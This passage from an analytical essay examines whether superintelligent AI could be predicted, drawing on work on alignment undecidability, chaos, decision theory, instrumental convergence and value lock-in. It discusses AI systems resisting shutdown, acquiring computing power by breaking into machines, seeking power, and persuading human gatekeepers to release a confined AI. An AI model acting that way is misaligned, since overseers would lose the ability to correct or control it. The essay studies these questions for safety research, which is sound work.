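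*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how someone might build a machine that people can check. One way is to start with simple components that have been proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. Another is to take a system that always halts and add a "judge" program, which examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The operators may not know what the system will produce, but they know that nothing the judge rejects will get out.

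The filter is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues consider writing the judge the main practical difficulty. The guarantee also fails if the system runs in an open-ended loop, as AI agents often do, because the judge may never receive a finished output. Forcing the system to stop after a fixed number of steps solves that problem.

If a system always halts and takes inputs of a fixed length, people could in principle skip the filter and test every input. But an input of 300 bits, less than 40 characters of text, already has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. So the number of tests is a more serious obstacle here than undecidability.

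The physicist Matthew Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem may not apply to containment. The theorem covers only properties of a program's inputs and outputs, but Fox thinks containment also depends on what happens in between. For example, one machine might write a dangerous secret in its memory, where an observer could read it, then erase it and give a harmless answer. Another machine could give exactly the same answers without ever writing the secret down. Fox concludes that the question remains open, but he suspects that no general test for containment exists, partly because Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI in five informal experiments, persuaded the human gatekeeper to release him in three. Those results are a good reason to worry about human gatekeepers, but they have little to do with whether a general test is computable.

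Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily low, though never zero. That may not satisfy someone who wants a guarantee against catastrophe, but it would serve a forecaster very well. The computability results don't address the difficulty of predicting a program's effects. As CSER acknowledges in its reply, people can know exactly what a program does and still fail to foresee what happens when it interacts with the world.

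### Knowing tomorrow's ideas today

Chapter 8 of the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) contains a story set in the Stone Age. A prophet predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The prophet describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the prophet has just invented it.

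MacIntyre was illustrating an argument that Karl Popper had made in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), against thinkers who claimed to have found laws that govern the course of history:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict now what they will only come to know later, because to predict it they would have to know it already.
3. Conclusion: nobody can predict the future course of history, insofar as it depends on the growth of knowledge.

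Popper thought that this applied to a calculating machine as much as to a human scientist, since neither can predict its own future results.

This is a serious problem for the irrationality objection. If the operators of a perfectly rational, controlled superintelligence asked it for a cure that depended on a concept nobody had yet thought of, they would be in the same position as the physician in 1700. Their position would not depend on the superintelligence being irrational, because discovering things is a rational activity.

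But the argument applies only to the content of new ideas. The Stone Age prophet could safely have predicted that people would find easier ways to move heavy loads. For decades, chip makers predicted fairly well how many transistors future chips would hold, long before engineers knew how to fit them.

Much new knowledge also needs no new concepts. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted the atomic weight and density of an undiscovered element, and in 1875 gallium was discovered with almost exactly those properties. MacIntyre could reply that Mendeleev already had the concept of an element and was predicting another instance of it. That seems right, but then the argument restricts prediction only where a discovery requires a new concept, and nobody knows how many of a superintelligence's discoveries would.

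Popper's argument also applied long before computers existed, so our ignorance after an intelligence explosion would be of the same kind as it is now. New ideas would come much faster, and a forecast that now holds for 50 years might then hold for one. This fits Hanson's thickening fog better than Vinge's wall. The argument doesn't rule out a superintelligence explaining its discoveries once it has made them.

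### Pinball and the weather

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that chaos limits what even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power could predict. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that two nearly identical starts soon lead to completely different results.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simple case. A ball bounces without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimeters, and the gap *L* between any two is at least 5 centimeters. Suppose that the ball's path is off by a small distance *d*. Because the disk is curved, the ball then strikes a spot where the surface is tilted differently, by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles that angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk,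 its path is off by at least

2*L* × *d*/*R* = 5*d*

So each bounce multiplies the error by five or more. At a factor of five, an error that starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ meters, is less than 0.002 millimeters after six bounces, about 0.2 millimeters after nine, and 2.4 centimeters after twelve. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the center of a disk could miss it.

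Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Even before that limit, measuring the ball ten thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about six bounces.

This argument has no premise about minds. It applies to a pinball machine, which has no goals, and it holds however rational the observer is. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often the ball will leave on the left, even when they cannot predict a particular run. In some systems, however, the statistics also change unpredictably.

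The practical limit is harder to determine. Meteorologists have long thought that detailed weather forecasts are impossible beyond about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts showed some skill as far as 33 days ahead. But they chose the adjustments by comparing the forecasts with the weather that followed, so no forecaster could have made those adjustments at the time.

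AI weather models may also be poor evidence about how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that such models lack the "butterfly effect", in which the smallest errors grow fastest, because their training data leave out small, rapid motions. One such model, Pangu-Weather, gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days when it moved forward 24 hours at a time. A version that moved forward one hour at a time had error growth more like the real atmosphere's, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Leaving out detail can therefore improve a forecast of the large-scale pattern, which is encouraging for attempts to predict the broad shape of a future without its details.

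Most critics of the pinball argument accept the calculation but deny that it matters much. In a LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, they point out that expert players can keep a ball in play for days. Heninger himself had noted that experts catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table. Unlike a forecaster, who has to get everything right at the start, a player can correct an error before it grows. If a machine could nudge the ball back to within a tenth of a millimeter of its intended path after every bounce, the ball would be only about half a millimeter off course at the next disk after a fairly direct hit, and the machine could keep correcting it indefinitely.

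In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed that small, well-timed changes to one setting can turn chaotic motion into repeating motion, even if nobody knows the equations beforehand. Experimenters soon did this with a physical system and switched it between two repeating motions at will.

Control can also work without making a system regular. *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (2026) describes a simulated fluid that occasionally produces violent bursts. In the run reported, a feedback controller prevented the bursts while adding very little energy. The fluid's state still varied a good deal, but it stayed calm. An observer could have predicted that no bursts would occur without being able to predict exactly what the fluid would do next.

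So a superintelligence might make the world more predictable by steering it, as in the irrationality objection, but only for people who knew where it was steering. Operators who had given the machine its goals might know that, but if it were self-motivated, it would steer the world somewhere they had not foreseen. The reply therefore depends on the machine's motives, although the argument from chaos does not.

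Steering also has limits. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's work, points out that corrections must arrive before the error has grown too large. If noise from individual atoms grew at every scale in the human brain, for example, controlling a person would require corrections on the scale of atoms. Weather control is still at an early stage. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) describes the first attempt to apply one promising feedback method to a simulated tropical cyclone.

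Still, chaos cannot make planning hopeless in general. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that people live in the same chaotic world, so an argument from chaos that ruled out successful planning by a superintelligence would rule it out for people too.

### The prediction problem

In an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the outcomes of running an AI system rather than its individual actions. They ask whether anyone could determine in advance if running the system will lead to an outcome in some chosen set, such as those in which humanity survives. They call this the prediction problem and suspect that it has no solution.

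Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that trying to predict a machine from its goals usually assumes that the problem of prediction has already been solved. If having a goal just means tending to behave in a certain way, as when we say that rabbits want carrots because they eat them, then people have to predict the behavior before they can know the goal. If a machine acquires its goals in training, nobody can be sure what it has learned. A robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze might have acquired a preference for red, and start painting the floor red once it has some paint. Writing goals directly into the machine would solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no prospect of anyone building a highly intelligent machine that way.

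The point about rabbits is weak, since someone who has watched a rabbit eat carrots all week can reasonably infer that it will eat one tomorrow. The point about training is much better, but nobody intended the robot to want red floors. The robot is therefore self-motivated, and the irrationality objection already includes the concession that such a machine could be unpredictable.

Their main argument does not need unintended goals:

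1. No intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated.
2. A method for predicting whether a system is safe would have to be simpler than the system.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system could use any method simpler than itself.
4. So if there were such a method, the system could use it to learn for certain, before deliberating, whether it would decide to do something dangerous.
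5. This contradicts step 1.
6. Conclusion: there is no such method.

The machine in this argument weighs reasons and acts on them, so the argument doesn't assume that it is irrational. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend step 1 as intuitively plausible but don't claim to prove it. They consider two ways around the later steps. First, engineers might prevent the machine from using the method, but nobody knows how to build a flexible learner that cannot learn one particular thing. Second, the method might be more complex than the machine, but then the method might also be intelligent, and people would need another method to predict it.

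They also concede that the argument applies only to predictions made with certainty. A person can be fairly sure, without thinking about it, that they won't have ice cream for dinner, and people might predict a machine's decisions with similar confidence. Nobody forecasts history with certainty anyway, so the argument has little force against forecasting. It still matters to anyone who wants proof that a machine is safe before switching it on.

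Even where certainty is the goal, step 1 looks false if the prediction concerns only one feature of the result. Suppose a machine chooses the dose of a drug, and a filter reduces any dose above 10 milligrams to 10. The machine may have to deliberate for an hour to find out which dose it will give, but it and everyone else can know beforehand that the patient will not receive more than 10 milligrams. Predicting safety likewise requires knowing only that the outcome will fall within a certain set. "Humanity survives" is much harder for a filter to check than a number, but that difficulty is not the contradiction the argument requires.

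Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 against merely probable predictions. They take it to mean that whatever controls a system must share that system's structure, in which case a controller for a superintelligence might be as dangerous as the superintelligence. This seems too strong. Kapitza's pendulum, an example from the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, stays balanced upside down as long as its pivot vibrates fast enough, and the vibrating pivot is nothing like a copy of the pendulum. The example may not carry over to a self-motivated superintelligence, however, because it might look for ways to escape.

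None of these arguments assumes an irrational machine, and only part of the prediction problem depends on unintended goals:

| Argument | Main premises | Assumes irrationality? | Assumes self-motivation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's Principle | Anyone who could predict every decision could copy them all; the machine decides better than people do | No, it assumes competence | No |
| Computability | A safety test must work for every program; a superintelligence can run any program | No | No |
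| Future knowledge | Knowledge shapes history; to describe a new idea is already to have it | No | No |
| Chaos | Small errors grow exponentially; no measurement is perfect; nobody corrects the errors | No | No |
| The prediction problem | No system can foresee its own deliberation with certainty; a safety test must be simpler than the system | No, it assumes a machine that weighs reasons | Only in the part about goals learned in training |

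## What decision theory predicts about a rational superintelligence

Decision theory studies how an agent with given goals and beliefs should choose. It defines "rational" precisely enough for calculation, so it is a reasonable way to test the irrationality objection.

### Unknown moves and a known result

An observer in a state of Vingean uncertainty is less sure of a stronger agent's actions but more sure of the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about both players' next moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely probably has a strength you missed if Deep Blue makes it,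 but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

So to forecast the game, you need both a forecast of each move and the knowledge that Deep Blue picks its moves because they help it win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident of arriving because he knows that his friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the streets.

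A commenter on the essay pointed out that a thermostat does the same thing. Set to 20 degrees, it keeps a room at 20 degrees, although nobody can say when it will switch the heating on. A predictable result therefore requires only something that keeps correcting errors. But a thermostat can do nothing about a broken boiler. Intelligence adds the ability to cope with more kinds of obstacle, as when the friend finds a way around a closed road.

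Chess ratings put numbers on this. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players expect 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives about 0.99. The formula contains nothing about moves, so the weaker player can use it without having any idea what the stronger one will play.

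When the gap is small, the result is also uncertain. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*. That is an average score of 0.58 per game, which the formula gives for a rating gap of about 58 points, though six games are too few to measure a gap that small. Ratings also come from past games, and nobody has a record of games against a superintelligence. Most importantly, the rules of chess define winning, whereas outside chess an observer would have to find out what the machine was trying to do.

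### Picking the best of N options

A simple model separates these points. An agent has *N* options. Each option's value for the agent's goal is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent sees all the values and takes the best option. An observer knows the goal and the set-up but cannot see the values.

To the observer all the options look alike, so the chance of guessing the agent's choice is 1/*N*. The result is easier to predict. The best value is below some number *x* only if all *N* values are, which has probability *x*^*N*. The average result is therefore

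∫₀¹ (1 − *x*^*N*) d*x* = 1 − 1/(*N* + 1) = *N*/(*N* + 1)

With two options, the observer guesses the choice correctly half the time and expects a result of 0.67. With 100 options, the observer guesses correctly only one time in 100 but expects a result of 0.99, and the result is above 0.97 about 95 percent of the time. If greater intelligence means finding and comparing more options, then it makes an agent's action harder to guess and, for the same reason, the result easier to predict.

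If the agent instead picks at random, the observer is no better at guessing the choice, and the result could fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The result averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.29, however many options there are. The irrationality objection is right about this comparison if the goal is to predict results. But irrational behavior need not be random. An agent that always takes the first option on a list is irrational, and anyone with the list can predict its action perfectly.

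Most consequences of a choice have nothing to do with the goal. Suppose an agent wants the strongest of several bridge designs, and each design also has a score for its effect on fish in the river. If the strength and fish scores are unrelated, the chosen design's fish score averages 0.5 and is as uncertain with 100 designs as with two. A superintelligence could therefore pursue a known goal with perfect skill and leave everything else about the future as uncertain as before. But if the strongest designs are always the worst for fish, so that the fish score is 1 minus the strength score, the strongest of 100 designs has an average fish score of 0.01. The result for fish is then quite predictable and very bad, as in Pinker's example of the flooded town.

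In the last version, the observer doesn't know the goal. Each option has a score on *K* different measures, all independent, and the agent's goal is to maximize one of them. If any of them is equally likely to be the goal, the average score on a particular measure is

(1/*K*) × *N*/(*N* + 1) + (1 − 1/*K*) × 1/2

With ten measures and 100 options, this comes to 0.55. The agent is far more capable than one that chooses at random, but someone who cares about just one of the ten measures can expect only a slightly better score from it.

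| Options | Chance of guessing the choice | Average result, known goal | Average result, random choice | Average unrelated side effect | Average score on one of ten measures, goal unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Greater ability does make an agent's goal easier to infer after it acts. Suppose the observer sees that the chosen option scored 0.99 on one measure, 0.90 on another and less on the rest. An agent with 100 options would very rarely get only 0.90 on the measure it was maximizing, so the measure with 0.99 is about 12,500 times as likely to be the goal. This inference works only if the real goal is on the observer's list, the agent isn't trying to mislead anyone, and the agent has already acted, by which time it may be too late.

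The model also makes the observer's task easier than it would really be, because it fixes the highest possible value at 1. A physician in 1700 could have predicted that a doctor of unlimited skill would choose one of the best possible treatments for an infection, but he would not have known whether the best was a cure or a slightly better poultice.

### The axioms behind expected utility

The agent in the model just takes the highest number. Real choices involve gambles between very different outcomes, and nothing guarantees that a single number can represent how much an agent wants each one. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that it can if the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms. Here *A*, *B* and *C* can be certain outcomes or gambles:

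1. Completeness: the agent prefers *A* to *B*, prefers *B* to *A*, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if it likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, then it likes *A* at least as much as *C*.
3. Continuity: if it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, then some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good to it as *B*.
4. Independence: if it prefers *A* to *B*, it also prefers a gamble between *A* and *C* to the same gamble with *B* in place of *A*.

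An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. The proof also provides a way to measure the utilities, on a scale where the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 0.7.

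This supports the irrationality objection, because someone who has measured a few of the agent's utilities can predict choices it has never faced. For example, this agent will take the third outcome for certain over a 60 percent chance of the best. But the method works only for outcomes that somebody has thought to ask about, and a superintelligence would often choose between outcomes that nobody had thought of.

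The usual argument that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms is that violating them makes it give up something for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of a dean with three contracts in 1955. You hold an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. You prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. You prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it has more prestige for slightly less money. But you prefer the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean charges you $20 for each swap, so after three swaps you have your original offer back and are $60 poorer.

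If you foresaw that the third swap would leave you paying for what you already had, you would take the assistant professorship and stop. But Gustafsson describes a version that works on people with foresight. Adapted to the dean's contracts, it begins with the dean offering to let you keep the full professorship for $20. If you refuse, he will offer the associate professorship for nothing, and if you refuse that, the assistant professorship for nothing. You know that you would accept the last offer, since you prefer the assistant post to the full one. So at the middle stage you would be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and you would take the associate post. You like that less than the full professorship, even at a cost of $20, so you pay at the start, although you could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers.

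Gustafsson thinks that arguments of this kind are compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, and that continuity has something close to one.

Someone with circular preferences could also escape by saying that "the full professorship when I could have kept it for free" is a different outcome from "the full professorship", and that they want it less. If an agent may divide up outcomes as finely as it likes, no sequence of choices is irrational, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, the hospital scheduler from earlier, whose choices went in circles, maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it makes those choices and 0 to every other history. So knowing that a machine maximizes expected utility doesn't let us rule out any behavior unless we also know what its utility depends on.

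Gustafsson's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. That stops the trick, but it also limits what a rational agent may want. The irrationality objection assumes that a rational mind can have any goals, and accepting this solution means weakening that assumption. In practice, forecasters restrict the goals themselves, for example by assuming that a chess program's goals concern only whether it wins, draws or loses, and not which squares its pieces visit. That is usually a safe assumption, but it comes from knowing about chess programs and doesn't follow from rationality, since a player who always wants to lose is just as rational as one who always wants to win.

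### Whether a machine would become rational

The objection also needs a reason to expect a superintelligence to be rational. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the best-known one in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). He asked whether people could predict how self-improving systems would behave after many generations, and argued that such systems would all converge on the kind of agent that von Neumann's work describes.

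*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) explains why a self-improving machine would tend to become rational. Someone with circular preferences among three cities will keep driving from one to the next, using up time and energy. Rivals who notice such a weakness can exploit it, so markets and natural selection push agents toward rationality, but they act only on weaknesses that someone is already exploiting. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for all its potential weaknesses and remove those worth the resources to fix. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) calls rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" for self-improving systems.

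If Omohundro is right, irrationality would be temporary, and a superintelligence would be more predictable than its predecessors. But the pressure toward rationality he describes may be weak. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it refuses to bet or never meets a clever bookmaker. It may even benefit from tolerating some incoherence, since keeping every belief consistent takes effort.

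Results like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describe what follows if an agent satisfies certain axioms. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) stresses that they don't show that an agent who violates the axioms can be exploited. The theorem itself therefore gives an agent no reason to satisfy them. Other arguments do involve exploitation, through sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

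*Summary*, Harris's outline of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, lists three claims that together would let people predict AI in this way: AI must avoid being exploited, avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and people can predict an agent that maximizes expected utility. Bales rejects the argument. The third claim matters most for the irrationality objection, and the scheduler shows that it is false unless people know something about the agent's goals.

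Some critics reject completeness, and without it a rational agent can be harder to predict. Suppose a medical machine values patients' comfort and lifespan, but its makers never told it how to trade one for the other. Faced with a treatment that adds two years and a lot of pain, it may neither prefer giving the treatment, nor prefer withholding it, nor be indifferent. An observer who knows everything the machine values still can't tell which it will choose. The machine isn't irrational, because its goals favor neither option, and people gave it all its goals. So the future could be harder to foresee even without the irrationality or unintended motives that the objection requires.

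*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that if people force such an agent to state a preference anyway, it can look less than rational even when it is fully rational, because its goals don't determine the answer and it may answer differently each time. Gustafsson would reply that someone could exploit the machine by getting it to swap one treatment for another that it cannot compare with the first, and then swap that for a slightly worse version of the first. The machine could avoid this by never accepting anything worse than what it had already given up. He thinks sticking to such a plan has its own problems, and philosophers have not settled the matter.

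A more practical doubt is that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls a serious drawback. An agent with ten possible actions at each of 50 steps has 10^50 courses of action to compare, so any physical machine must take shortcuts. Its makers might know its goals exactly and still not know which shortcuts it would take, or when those shortcuts would lead to mistakes. Good had already allowed for the effort of thinking, so a machine that settles for a rough answer can count as rational even though its mistakes can surprise people.

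### Bostrom's three routes to prediction

Bostrom thinks people could predict some things about a superintelligence even if they couldn't understand much of its thinking. He agrees with Pinker that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, but he gives three ways people could still learn about a machine's goals.

One way to make a superintelligence predictable is for its designers to reliably give it a goal that it keeps. People could then predict that it will pursue that goal, and that it will do so more resourcefully the smarter it is. The irrationality objection relies on something close to this. *Math for AI safety* observes that being able to predict an agent's effective utility function from how engineers trained it would be an important advance, which implies that they cannot do so yet.

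People might also predict a superintelligence through inheritance. If someone made one by copying a human brain into a computer and enhancing it, the machine might keep some of the original person's motives, though Bostrom warns that copying or enhancement could corrupt them. People could foresee any motives it kept because it was like a human, even though, according to the irrationality objection, being human-like is what makes a mind unpredictable.

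Bostrom's remaining route doesn't require knowing the final goal. Some things are useful for almost any purpose, so a competent agent will probably seek them whatever its final goal is. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples are staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro had made a similar list, which he illustrated with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win if somebody unplugs it, so it will resist. It can use more computing power, so it may break into other machines. The trouble comes from the robot rationally pursuing the goal people gave it.

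Bostrom uses the same reasoning to support his 1998 prediction of a growing sphere. A machine that can build a self-replicating spacecraft can reach a large part of the universe with a single launch. Even a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to defend it. A machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could use ever more equipment to keep checking that it had made 32.

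If this argument works, a rational superintelligence would be partly predictable even if it were self-motivated, with goals that nobody intended. The two conditions in the irrationality objection would then be less alike than they seem, because self-motivation alone would not make the machine completely unpredictable. Bostrom expects people to be able to predict that the machine will pursue these instrumental goals, but not which specific actions it will take, since it might exploit physics that nobody has discovered.

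### Disputes about convergent goals

Each item on Bostrom's list has exceptions. He admits that a machine might change its final goals to win others' trust, for example by coming to value keeping promises for its own sake. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that machines in a very competitive environment might rewrite their goals to gain an advantage in bargaining and making threats, until their goals were nearly the same. An observer who understood the competition could then predict the machines' goals better than someone who knew only what their makers had intended.

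*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Once an agent abandons a goal, it has no reason to take the means to it, so it is not irrational for failing to take them. If so, we may not be able to infer a rational machine's future goals from its present ones. The argument seems to have less force for a machine that maximizes expected utility over the future. Such a machine would refuse a change that would make it work against its present goal next year, because it would count next year's losses now, but it can refuse only the changes it foresees.

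Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the thesis conflates what would help an agent with what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To predict that a machine will disempower humanity, someone would have to show that it wants power enough to do so despite anything else it values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that these scenarios assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas chatbots select their answers partly at random from the plausible ways to continue a conversation. This is a good objection to treating every AI system as a chess robot, but it is less convincing about a superintelligence that has rewritten itself in the way Omohundro describes, if one ever does.

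Thorstad also criticizes a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, the best-known attempt to prove that most agents would seek power. The proof works by counting goals. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down, and so remain in one state forever, or enter a room with 99 states and stay in whichever it likes best. If every way of assigning values to the 100 states is equally likely, 99 percent of such agents will find their best state in the room and so avoid shutdown.

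Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 900 states and the room has 100, the same counting implies that 90 percent of agents will count sheep forever. If that is right, Dreamland is an easy way to make the machines safe. One could reject this conclusion because a sensible agent would value all that sheep-counting about equally, but then the number of states can't support the argument about shutdown either. Thorstad adds that a particular agent acts on the values it has, so what most rearrangements of those values would favor is little evidence of what it will do.

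Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from randomly chosen desires, and finds that rationality makes some choices more likely than others, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's desires. If rational machines tend to leave less to chance, the world they run may have fewer accidents, roughly as the irrationality objection implies. But this would make the world easier to predict only for people who knew what the machines had arranged instead.

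*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) finds more support for convergence on power, and it is the most useful paper for forecasting because it proves both what convergence can predict and what it can't. It considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and has random goals, with no outcome favored in advance. If one situation lets the agent do everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the situation extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually gives an agent more options than death, because by doing nothing, a living agent can generally get whatever would have happened after its death.

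Most choices involve giving something up, though, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such agents will tend to choose. For example, a machine might face ten possible futures and have two options. It can rule out one future and leave the other nine equally likely, or it can make one future three times as likely as each of the others. A machine that is happy with every future but one will rule that one out, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.92. A machine that is happy with only one future will make that future more likely, which gives it 0.25 instead of 0.11. Neither option is more powerful for both machines, so predicting which one a random agent is more likely to take requires knowing whether such agents are usually satisfied by many futures or few.

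Tarsney expects convergence to predict more if a machine has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. A machine with almost any goal would have reason to seek such power, unless it already expects to do very well without it or the downsides of trying are too great. Convergence predicts much less if many agents of similar strength hold each other in check, as people and states do now, because seeking power is then risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life.

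## What control over a superintelligence's goals would make predictable

Someone who knows nothing about a machine's goals can predict little beyond that it will generally seek things like survival and resources. People who chose its goals should be able to predict far more. Bostrom made the boldest version of this argument in his 1998 comment on Vinge.

### The track hypothesis

His argument goes roughly as follows:

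1. People will create the first superintelligences, or will become them, so they can influence what those minds value.
2. A superintelligence will have its creators' values unless somebody makes a serious mistake.
3. It will not later abandon its most fundamental values.
4. Its technology will let it make the world conform to those values.
5. Conclusion: anyone who can work out what the creators will value can predict what the world will be like.

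Bostrom suggested listing the values that the most influential people might plausibly hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value defines an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Under his "track hypothesis", once events start moving toward one of these states, they keep going until they reach it, like a train on a track. A forecaster who can't tell which track history will take can still give each a probability, which is all Nielsen asked of a prediction.

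Bostrom saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one. Many people doubt step 3 because they expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to reject a petty goal and choose a worthier one. Bostrom replied that this tendency is at most a law of human psychology, and perhaps not even that.

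Step 2 is weaker than it looks. An unintended goal requires a mistake by the creators, but that doesn't make it unlikely, since programmers often write bugs by mistake. The argument also assumes that the creators agree with each other.

### Keeping values in place

The track hypothesis requires values that last, which have been rare in history. Rulers die, their successors want other things, and institutions gradually change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that values could be made to last with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. The philosopher William MacAskill restates their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a dominant power that wants its constitution to last indefinitely.

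The power first builds an AGI that understands the constitution and whose goal is to enforce it. It gives this AGI authority over the police and military machines, and stores copies in several places so that no single accident can destroy them all. The working copies will learn and change, so the power regularly reloads the original to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

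He gives other reasons to expect stability. Rulers might live indefinitely, or design subjects who agree with them. A civilization that had already made nearly every possible discovery would no longer face upheavals from new inventions. Even a short period of security might be enough, because a government that was safe for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40.

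This is all speculative. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in to argue that this century may matter more than any other, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists it among the weakest points of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Hanson, reviewing an earlier book by MacAskill in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that living forever does not keep anyone's values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values change a great deal. Immortality doesn't lead to a takeover either, since many immortals could go on competing. Hanson allows that competition might eventually favor whichever values are fittest. People might then be able to predict the winning values by studying competition, but knowing the makers' intentions would help them little.

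Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, an essay against the idea that one agent could rule the future, argues that stable values are impossible. It says that any dominant power contains factions with their own interests, and that nothing forces them to cooperate without an outside enemy. Most of its evidence comes from human minds and governments, which cannot compare copies of themselves line by line as a machine could. I expect factions would be a smaller problem for such a machine, though copies that do different jobs might still develop different goals.

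Even if lock-in works, it would not necessarily make the future predictable to people today. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as an event that sharply reduces uncertainty about some feature of the long-run future, which could turn out in many ways beforehand but only a few afterwards. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in a single slot. If lock-in happened in 2100, people in 2101 might be able to predict the next thousand years, but the unknowability claim is about what people can know now, before lock-in.

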